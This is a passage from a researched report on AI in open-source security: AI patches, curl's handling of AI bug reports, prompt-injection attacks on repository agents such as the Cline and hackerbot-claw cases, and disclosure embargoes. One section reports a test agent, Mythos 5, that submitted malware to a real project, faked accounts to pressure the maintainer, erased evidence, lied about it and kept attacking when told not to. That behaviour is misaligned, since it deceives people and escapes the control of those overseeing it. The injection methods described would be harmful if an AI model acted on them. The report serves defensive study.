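The comparison is hard to use in practice because it needs a correctly fixed program, which nobody has for a new bug. Google's second model compares the patched code with the original instead, but a good fix sometimes has to change the original's behaviour. Even comparing a patch with a correct fix misses some faults. When the researchers reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check, 7% still left part of the root cause in place.

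Another approach is to attack the patch. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to write a fix and another to look for a new way to exploit the same flaw. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the second agent succeeded in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first exploit. The next version of the patch then had to block each new exploit too. On a separate set of attacks that the projects' official fixes stop, patches made this way blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code.

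### People write incomplete fixes too

Iranmanesh and colleagues also found gaps in the official fixes, including one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file in an archive so that the library wrote it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's path began with the folder's path. But the check compared only characters, so if the folder was called `target`, a file in the neighbouring folder `target_EVIL` passed. The project closed the gap in 2025. The researchers confirmed 14 gaps of this kind that projects later closed, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

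*SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw completely and 5% introducing a new one. That is well below the failure rates in PatchBench, but the figures are hard to compare. The plexus-utils gap went unnoticed for years, so estimates for human patches may miss many defects. Shen and colleagues searched for defects systematically, and the bugs they used were unusually difficult. A fairer test would give experienced developers the same tasks and run their patches through the same checks.

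### Who owns a fix that the maintainer doesn't fully understand?

If a merged patch breaks something a year later, users will complain to the project's maintainer. Kilian and Ingram invite feedback on the patches, but don't promise that Google will repair one that later turns out to be wrong. In practice, the maintainer is responsible for the fix, even if only Google's engineer and a model worked through the reasoning behind it.

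Maintainers have always accepted some code they didn't fully understand, especially from contributors who knew a subject better. But a regular contributor is often still there to explain the code when it fails. Google could offer similar help by naming the engineer who reviewed each patch and having that person answer later questions, much as GitHub Security Lab researchers do for their reports. This would be harder if Google stopped reviewing patches by hand.

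A maintainer who can't verify a patch may rely on the explanation that comes with it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 Master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two patches that had passed the relevant tests (*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*). Participants valued correctness, but they also preferred patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw, kept existing functions working and looked easy to apply.

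A clear explanation is worth asking for, but it is weak evidence that a patch is right. The wrong mruby patch would have been easy to explain because it added a sensible-looking check where the program crashed. The correct fix changed a number in another part of the program and would have needed a longer explanation.

After each choice, Iannone and colleagues told participants that a person had written one patch and AI the other, although AI had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted to a bias, but most ignored the information. Labelling AI patches may therefore lead maintainers to reject some good ones. The labels are still worthwhile because a maintainer needs to know whether anyone can answer questions about the code. Most participants were students looking at unfamiliar projects, so experienced maintainers may react differently.

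Rejecting every patch the maintainer doesn't fully understand would also be risky, because the known flaw would stay unfixed. A narrow check that blocks the known attack can be better than nothing if it doesn't break anything else. The maintainer could merge it as a temporary fix and keep the bug report open until someone can explain the root cause. Closing the report as soon as the crash stops is more dangerous, because people will assume the flaw is gone.

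Projects could also record in the commit message that CodeMender wrote a patch. If a later commit has to repair the patch, a "Fixes:" line like the kernel's would link the two. After a year or so, anyone could count how many of Google's patches needed another fix and compare them with patches people wrote for similar bugs.

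## The curl project's experience with AI findings

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies have sent findings to curl, so one small team has judged the output of many tools on the same code. curl has about 176,000 lines of C and an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Seven people handled its security reports in 2025, and only Daniel Stenberg worked on the project full-time. Stenberg regularly publishes how many reports arrive and how many are correct.

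### Invented reports and the end of the bounty

Starting in 2019, curl paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. In the second half of 2024 it began receiving many worthless AI-generated reports, which maintainers call slop. LWN describes one from May 2025 that claimed to exploit curl's HTTP/3 code, but the function it named did not exist and the debugger session it included was fake. Stenberg admits he wasted far too much time on it. That month he started banning people who sent slop. He also said, in a statement that OSnews reproduces, that the project had not seen a single valid report made with AI help.

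By July 2025 curl was getting about two security reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of the reports were AI slop and about 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities. The other three quarters were neither, but he suspected that many of them also involved AI.

Three or four people spent 30 minutes to three hours each on every report, or between 1.5 and 12 hours in total. Only one report in 20 was genuine, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirmed. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since few reports took everyone three hours. But some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up their time for the week.

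curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped that this would remove the incentive to send invented reports. Money can't be the whole explanation for them, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports.

Reports did fall sharply in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, so it is hard to say which change caused the drop. The team disliked GitHub's system, partly because it did not let them publish invalid reports or label them as slop, and went back to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. The number of reports soon reached a record, but this time most of them were good.

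### The lists of autumn 2025

Useful AI findings began to arrive while the slop was still getting worse. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) identifies a report from Google's Big Sleep team, dated 11 August 2025, as the first in which AI seemed to have accurately found a vulnerability in curl.

A month later the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for Kerberos logins over FTP. The flaw was real, but nobody could reach it because the feature was so broken, and the project deleted the feature. Rogers had been using AI analysers, mainly one from ZeroPath. He told etn.se that he had hesitated to contact curl for fear of ending up in its "hall of shame". Stenberg asked for the whole unreviewed list of findings and offered to sort it himself.

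The list had more than 200 entries, although curl already ran six other analysis tools and fixed everything they reported. One entry concerned Telnet, an old protocol in which the byte 255 marks a command. To send 255 as ordinary data, a program has to send it twice, and curl didn't do this for some values that users could set. Another was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade.

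Stenberg thinks the AI tools found so much mainly because they can read source code without building it. curl can be built in a great many combinations for different systems and libraries, and a conventional analyser checks only the combinations somebody builds. The AI tools also compare the code with its comments and with the protocol's rules, though an out-of-date comment can mislead them.

The first list led to about 50 fixes. More lists followed from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. The final count was 809 possible issues, and the project had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The share for the first list alone was higher, at about a quarter. Some of the remaining 85% were also true, since many findings in at least the first list were correct but too minor to change.

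By May 2026 the tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, but few concerned vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought that "probably a dozen or more" of the findings had become CVEs, which is about one for every 20 fixes. Even so, Aisle alone had accounted for 35 CVEs by October, more than any other group or person in curl's history. Its engineers worked closely with the project and wrote several dozen commits, so these results came from their work as well as from the tool.

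### What Mythos found

In spring 2026 curl accepted an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the Linux Foundation. It never received access, but someone who had it scanned the code and sent a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that after several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

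The report also listed about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He added that when the earlier tools were used, curl had more bugs and they were easier to find.

On the same day, Walker (2026) ignored that difference in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, a post on ZeroPath's blog. The post compared nearly 170 fixes from Rogers's work with the single vulnerability Mythos found. It left out the 20 or so ordinary bugs Mythos also found, although most of the 170 fixes were for ordinary bugs too. It also compared the first tool to search the code with one that searched it months later, when many of the flaws were gone. A fair test would run both tools on the same old version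 of curl.

The Mythos report listed curl's HTTP/2 code among the parts it covered and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find and report a memory error in how curl handles HTTP/2 uploads. A malicious server could make curl keep using memory it had already released and, in the worst case, could run the server's own code on the user's computer. Running that code would require an upload of about the right size, a particular pattern of memory use and several other conditions, so a crash was much more likely. The curl project still rated the flaw's severity as high, its first such rating since 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

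If the bug was already in the code in May, the first scan missed the worst curl vulnerability in three years. Either way, Stenberg's verdict in May looks a little hasty as a judgement on Anthropic's tools, though it was reasonable for the report he received.

### AI reviewers on curl's own changes

curl also uses AI to review pull requests before merging them. In October 2025 Stenberg had found GitHub's Copilot "mostly underwhelming" as a reviewer and did not use it. He began testing two AI reviewers on his own changes in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, and by May 2026 the project regularly used Copilot and a competing product from Augment Code.

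The AI reviewers are most useful late in a review. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A human in control* that they often find another issue or two in a fairly complicated change after the human reviewers have run out of objections. Their comments are usually worth acting on, and the wrong ones are easy to dismiss. Curl's experience has been much better than Phillip Lougher's with SquashFS, probably in part because curl's maintainers chose the tools themselves and can ignore a comment without justifying it to anyone.

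Stenberg still considers human reviews much better, because people notice when a change does not fit curl's architecture or is heading in the wrong direction. He also wants to know how most of curl works, which helps him debug it and make decisions about it, and he would lose that knowledge if he left reviewing to a machine. The curl project has not published how many comments the AI reviewers make or how many bugs they miss, so this account relies on Stenberg's impressions, though he had been sceptical and changed his mind.

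Relying on free services is also risky. For more than a decade curl relied on scans by Coverity, a conventional analyser. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that the service had been down for several weeks, with no word on whether it would return. He did not expect to miss it much because curl had several other tools. A project that used only Coverity would have lost all its automated scanning without being told.

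### How the same findings can score 91% or 11%

The table shows how the curl project judged four sets of findings. The third set came from a week that Trail of Bits spent on curl's code as part of its work with OpenAI.

| Findings | What curl received | Real problems | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, autumn 2025 | 809 possible issues | about 120 fixed (15%) | no separate count |
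| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues | all but a few | 1 (5%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the tools, because each set of findings started from a different kind of claim. The 809 were unchecked suspicions. The Trail of Bits list did not present every item as a vulnerability, so 5% is not a poor result. Mythos's percentages cover only its five claimed vulnerabilities. Including its ordinary bugs would raise its share of real problems from 40% to nearly 90% and lower its share of vulnerabilities from 20% to about 4%.

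Vendors usually count successes. ZeroPath reports around 170 problems found and fixed in curl, which is a real achievement, but the figure doesn't include how many entries someone had to read to find them. It is also higher than the roughly 120 that curl counted from ZeroPath's and Aisle's lists combined. Later fixes may explain the gap, and Rogers also used other analysers.

A hired firm typically judges whether a flaw is real. By that standard, which is close to the one behind Anthropic's true positive rate, about 91% of OSS Scanner's 45 findings were correct. curl's maintainers also have to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability, because each vulnerability needs a CVE, a written advisory and an update by everyone who uses the affected code. By their standard, only 11% of the findings were correct. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs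 vulnerabilities. Four of the findings were wrong by either standard. Three weren't bugs, and the fourth had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

curl had also become stricter by then. It now treats more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs, so some of the 36 findings it downgraded might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Some reporters contest such decisions. In one case curl wrongly accepted a website's certificate if the address began with a dot, which is not a legal address on the internet. curl fixed the bug but refused to issue a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and it asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026 before agreeing with the project.

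### From bad reports to too many good ones

In March 2026, Axios linked the large number of poor reports to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that lets almost anyone search projects for bugs and automatically send the results to maintainers. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said that many people submitting reports could no longer answer questions about them. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time.

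Slop was disappearing at curl at about the same time. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes an April post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports that proved to be vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the slop. In October, Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Asking reporters whether they used AI, which curl began doing in May 2025, therefore no longer helps separate good reports from bad.

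The reports now often include a working reproducer, which used to be among the hardest parts of a report to create. They are also far too long. One in December 2025 ran to 736 lines, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*.

The reports improved, but curl's workload did not fall. In May 2026, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). On one day that month, curl received 18 reports, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (*[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). For every 100 reports in 2025, about 5 of them valid, curl was now getting 200, about 30 of them valid. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities had therefore risen from about 95 to 170, even though their share had fallen. About half of those 170 would have described ordinary bugs worth fixing, since 43% of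 all reports in 2026 did.

By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bug bounty had produced in almost seven years. Nearly all were low or medium severity. The fixes make users safer, but in May Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he was worried about his colleagues.

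### A month off, then public reports

curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers felt relief within days and returned to features they had neglected, as Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recounts. No new customers signed up to keep their access. He took this to mean that companies using curl were not worried, but many of them may simply not have known about the break.

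The team expected a backlog of reports when it reopened. At more than one a day, a month's worth would have been over 30, but seven came in the first week, one of them valid (*[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). Perhaps many reporters had moved on to other projects, where Stenberg saw no slowdown. The relief was short, as curl's September release fixed nine vulnerabilities and its October release fixed 22.

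On 26 October curl began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. He accepts that this will give attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, and sees no way to avoid it. Under this policy he posted the 45 findings from OSS Scanner in the public tracker, over several days to spare the team. When he wrote about them in mid-November, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed and publicly visible. He was also considering whether curl should leave the programme if its findings remained so trivial.

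## Attacks on and by agents that work in repositories

curl's maintainers read outsiders' reports themselves. Many other projects let an AI agent read new issues and pull requests first, to sort them, answer them or look for bugs. More than 10,000 automated workflows in public repositories use Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, an account from the software company Datadog. These agents save maintainers time, but they also let strangers write text that goes straight into a program with some power over the project.

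### Why a monitoring agent is a way in

An agent that watches a public repository has to read issues, comments, commit messages and code from people nobody has vetted. It may also hold access tokens that let it label issues, change files or publish a release. An outsider has none of these permissions but can try to make the agent use them.

In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it to make the agent act against its operator's wishes. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should examine as one stream of text. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to obey only the first, but no known method makes it do so every time. Open-source projects have a further problem because their agents' instructions are often public. For example, an attacker targeting one of Datadog's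 agents referred to specific safety rules in that agent's prompt.

Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one injection past Claude Opus 4.6. The chance is 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% after only ten attempts for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. If attempts were independent, each one against Opus would have about a 0.24% chance of success, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a nine in ten chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and newer models probably resist better. But opening an issue takes little effort, and maintainers who choose a cheap model to sort issues may be taking a larger risk than they realise.

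Sashiko tends to accept what commit messages claim, which suggests that misleading context can sway AI reviewers even when it contains no hidden command. An attacker may therefore use such context just to keep a review agent from flagging their code. The recall figures for these agents come almost entirely from bugs that people introduced by accident or that testers planted, so they provide little evidence of how well the agents catch code written to get past a reviewer.

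### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline, an AI coding tool, had a Claude-based bot that sorted incoming issues in its repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an outsider could use prompt injection against this bot to get the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported the problem privately, but Willison (2026) writes that Cline did not deal with the report promptly. Khan made the problem public on 9 February 2026, and eight days later an unknown attacker exploited it, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

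The attacker published a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the package was identical to the previous release except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Axios had linked to junk reports. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. By then, the compromised version had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Probably fewer machines were affected than that title suggests, because automated build systems also download packages.

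Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline found no evidence that the attacker had obtained user data, according to the AI Incident Database. But the damage was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords from every developer who updated.

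*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test material before Khan published anything. So delaying publication would not have kept the weakness secret. Cancelling the token in time would have stopped the release, but the token still worked on 17 February. Fixing or removing a vulnerable bot doesn't disable credentials that someone has already copied.

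Cline revoked the token that day. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* adds that the company removed the AI bot and now publishes each release with a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. Plate recommends that other projects adopt short-lived credentials too and revoke their old tokens, because a project that leaves the old tokens active has only added a second way to publish.

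### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days after the Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows on GitHub. A workflow is a job that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a test that runs on each new pull request. Some projects had set up their workflows so that a stranger's pull request could run commands with the project's permissions. In late February and early March, the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* lists projects from Microsoft and Datadog among the targets, as well as RustPython, a version of the Python language.

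The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, according to Pillar Security. A profile description doesn't prove this, and a person may have chosen the targets or directed the attacks. Whether an agent or a person was responsible matters little to the victims, since the weaknesses were ordinary configuration mistakes that a human attacker could also have exploited. An agent makes it easier to search many repositories for them.

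The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities and is maintained by Aqua Security. A timeline that Robert compiled from the lead maintainer's audit logs begins with a pull request just after midnight on 27 February. About 12 hours later, the attacker started using a stolen token. A day and a half after that, the attacker deleted all releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, made the repository private and put an empty one in its place. HEAL Security reports that the attacker also uploaded a suspicious file to Trivy's code editor extension, and that Aqua later restored the repository and published version 0.69.2. Someone watching the logs could have noticed the token's unusual activity long before the releases were deleted.

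The campaign also targeted other AI agents. In one repository, hackerbot-claw replaced the project's instruction file for Claude. An agent that treats such a file as instructions from its operator needs to read the maintainers' version rather than the one in a stranger's pull request.

The security company StepSecurity identified the campaign on 1 March. Robinson (2026) warned other projects through the Open Source Security Foundation in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Pillar Security says that all affected projects have since fixed their workflows, but that thousands of other repositories still have the same mistakes.

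### How Datadog's screening worked

Datadog sells security products, and its account of the campaign also advertises its methods. The account is still useful because it gives exact times and acknowledges that one attack got through.

The company receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week. An AI system called BewAIre reads each change in two stages, classifies it as benign or malicious, and gives a reason. Malicious verdicts go to a security team, which decides whether to act.

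| Time on 27 February (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | hackerbot-claw opens its first pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The workflow runs the attacker's command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | BewAIre raises an alert |
| 5:44:30 | hackerbot-claw opens a second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The workflow runs the new command |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker adds a harmless commit on a separate branch |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix for the workflow |

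BewAIre needed only 33 seconds, but the attacker's command had already run. The first attack failed for another reason, and the second succeeded 18 minutes after the first alert. Such screening quickly alerts a company to a problem, but it can't prevent an attack that starts the moment a pull request opens. To prevent one, the project would have to delay its workflows until screening finished or require a maintainer to approve them.

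The attack did limited damage because company-wide rules stopped the workflow from changing the main branch or approving pull requests, and the workflow held no important secrets. Two hours later, the same account opened two issues containing prompt injections aimed at a Claude agent that assigns issues to teams. Claude detected both attempts and continued its task. Datadog says that even a successful injection would not have reached any sensitive secrets.

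The company doesn't give BewAIre's false-alarm rate here, or say how many malicious changes it has missed. At 10,000 pull requests a week, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false alerts a week, and the few real attacks would be easy to overlook. A volunteer project may receive far fewer changes, but it is unlikely to have anyone reading alerts early in the morning.

### An agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malware

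In the Cline and hackerbot-claw cases, somebody presumably wanted to attack the projects. In July 2026 an agent attacked an open-source project without being asked to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

UK AISI ran its tests under unusually permissive conditions. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a configuration mistake led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6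 Sol did so in one of 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). After a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and called the malware an accident, The Record reports. It then arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI reports no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

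The institute's security team noticed the unsanctioned actions on 28 July, three days after they began, because data was leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. It removed what the agents had left behind with GitHub's help, including messages in which one agent offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge. Later agents had found these messages and reused the accounts. AISI is now restricting internet access in such tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

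Mythos 5 had stated that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered by replaying the incident with simulated tools and adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An agent's good answers about what it should do are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave during a hard task.

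The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. All the scenarios were security challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary coding agents. GPT-6 Astra also usually said that its tools were returning invented results. The improvement in newer Claude models is hard to interpret because they suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. If suspicion explains it, maintainers would benefit much less, since a real repository gives an agent less reason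 to suspect a test.

A project's contributors may now include agents, some of which may pursue goals unrelated to the project. Junk reports waste maintainers' time, but an agent like this one also tries to win their trust. Several accounts supporting a patch used to suggest that several people wanted it, but one agent can now create them all. Maintainers should therefore give more weight to tests they have run themselves and to people they already know. Mythos 5 also treated a file of instructions for Claude in the repository as a sign that an AI agent was processing the repository's contents and was the intended target. Projects that openly use AI agents may attract this kind of attack, although hiding the file would be a poor defence.

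### Permissions for repository agents

The simplest protection is to give an agent read-only access. An agent that reviews code has to read it and post comments, but doesn't have to change files. An agent that writes patches can put them in a separate branch that it can't merge. Read-only access still leaves some risk. If an agent can read confidential vulnerability reports as well as public issues, a successful injection could make it post a comment revealing an unpatched flaw. Hamsen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting an agent to the specific files its task requires.

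Projects should also keep secrets out of any job that processes outsiders' text. Using separate jobs was not enough at Cline, where the job that sorted issues shared stored files with the one that published releases, so an attacker could get from one to the other. An agent usually still needs at least one secret, the key used to pay for its model. A thief could cost the project money with that key but couldn't publish a release with it, and a spending limit would cap the loss.

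Another approach is to split the work between a part that reads and a part that acts. In an example from Datadog, Claude reads the title of a pull request and must choose one of three labels. An ordinary program checks that the answer is one of the three. If it is, a separate step, which holds the token, applies the label. An injection can at worst make Claude choose the wrong label. The method works much less well when the first agent must write a summary, a review or a patch, because free text can carry an attacker's instructions to a second agent and no simple program can check it.

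The last safeguard is human approval before a merge or a release. It worked in the AISI incident, but the institute warns that in several cases it succeeded only narrowly and depended on people being vigilant. Attackers can hide a few bad lines in a large change, and an overworked maintainer may approve it after an AI review finds no problems. Approval also has to cover every way of publishing. The Cline attacker didn't need a maintainer to merge anything, because the stolen token could publish a package directly.

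Most of these settings are free, but they take time to understand, and maintainers who work alone often have the least time. They could start by cancelling every long-lived token that can publish or delete releases. Attackers did the most serious damage at both Cline and Trivy with stolen tokens, and replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived credentials helps even if the next attacker exploits a weakness unrelated to AI.

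## Vulnerability disclosure and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Attackers can also learn about a project's flaws from the way people report and fix them. To prevent this, researchers and maintainers use coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a vulnerability tells the maintainers privately, and both sides keep the details secret under an embargo until a fix is out or a deadline passes, often after 90 days.

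Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, describes vulnerability disclosure as an exchange. The reporter gives the project a rare insight and keeps it confidential, and in return the maintainers reply quickly and give credit, which they don't owe to people who report ordinary bugs. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go language's security team, thinks this exchange no longer makes sense because maintainers and attackers can both get the same insight from a language model.

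### How long a flaw stays secret

An embargo protects users only while no attacker finds the flaw independently. If other people discover the flaw at random, and the average wait for the next discovery is *m* days, the chance that nobody else has found it after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*m*).

| Average wait for the next discovery | Still secret after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
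| 5 years | 99.6% | 98% | 95% |
| 6 months | 96% | 85% | 61% |
| 30 days | 79% | 37% | 5% |

A 90-day embargo makes sense if someone else would take five years to find the same flaw, but not if they would take a month. The actual time varies from flaw to flaw, and there are signs that it has become much shorter. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk) describes a Linux flaw that two researchers reported independently, nine hours apart. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. An attacker with those tools could find the same flaws and would not report them to the maintainers.

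That month, a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) proposed treating every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and dropping embargoes for such flaws. In April, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports, had summarised the counter-argument that these models are slow and expensive to run, so others may not repeat a search even if they could. This argument is more convincing for an obscure library than for the kernel. Stanley still advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

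For severe flaws in widely used software, an embargo may still be worthwhile. In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI to find flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Attackers could use them to run their own code on sites built with WordPress or Drupal. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP acknowledged them on 21 September and fixed versions came out on 21 October. Willison notes that exploits had begun circulating the night before because of a leak in the disclosure process. If nobody exploited the flaws before then, the embargo protected those sites for eight weeks. But nearly half of that time passed before PHP acknowledged the reports, so a faster reply could have shortened the embargo and made a leak less likely. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho, 2026) points out that details can leak from every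 mailbox and developer's computer involved.

curl's decision to take reports of low and medium severity in public limits this effort to the worst flaws. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, recommends similar policies to other projects. The volunteer who maintained the XML library libxml2 had gone further in 2025, when he decided to make all security reports public at once and fix them when maintainers had time, as LWN reported. curl's compromise seems better for users, but it relies on reporters to judge severity correctly. If someone posts a critical flaw publicly as a medium one, the project can't make it secret again.

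### Small clues and fast exploits

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) argues that attackers no longer need the details of a flaw, only a rough idea of where to look. Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, released a security fix for cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language, in August 2026. The trading firm Jane Street had privately passed on a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files outside the server's shared folder by using an address containing `../`.

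Before studying the patch, Madhavapeddy asked an agent to look for problems in how the code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. Creating a working exploit took under a minute. He then opened a public pull request so that others could check the fix. About ten minutes later, his website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack.

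The timing is only suggestive, because scanners try path traversal on websites all the time. Madhavapeddy doesn't give the usual rate of such requests, but if the site received one an hour on average, there would be a 15% chance of seeing at least one in any ten minutes. His experiment with the agent is better evidence. It may understate the problem, since a commenter in the Hacker News discussion suspected that an agent would often find such a flaw even if the rumour were invented. In that case, attackers could try one kind of flaw after another without waiting for a clue.

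Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. But a CVE description contains far more information than a rumour. He adds that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation now typically comes before the patch. This average fell below zero in 2024, when agents were much weaker, so AI can't explain the whole drop.

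He considers three responses and finds a problem with each, as tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms* summarises:

- Maintainers can prepare a fix in one of GitHub's temporary private forks, which hide it from the public. But the project's usual automated tests don't run there, so a security fix might get less testing than an ordinary change.
- Projects can ship fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome. But Chrome is a single program that updates itself, while a library may be part of a hundred products whose makers each decide when to update.
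- Cloud providers can block an attack in the network before it reaches the vulnerable software. Open-source projects have no network of their own where they could do the same.

Private forks look the most promising for small projects, because GitHub could fix the problem by letting tests run in them. But keeping fixes private also takes work. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on Hacker News that he had considered merging security fixes straight into the public code instead of keeping a dozen of them on separate branches and resolving the conflicts at release time. He decided to keep them private for now.

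### Fixes that nobody announced

Some projects fix a vulnerability in a commit that looks like routine maintenance and announce the flaw only after users have had time to update. As jefftk points out, this works less well now that AI can cheaply check every commit. A developer who built a tool to do this reported on Hacker News that models of GPT-5.5's class identify hidden fixes "quite reliably", but gave no error rates.

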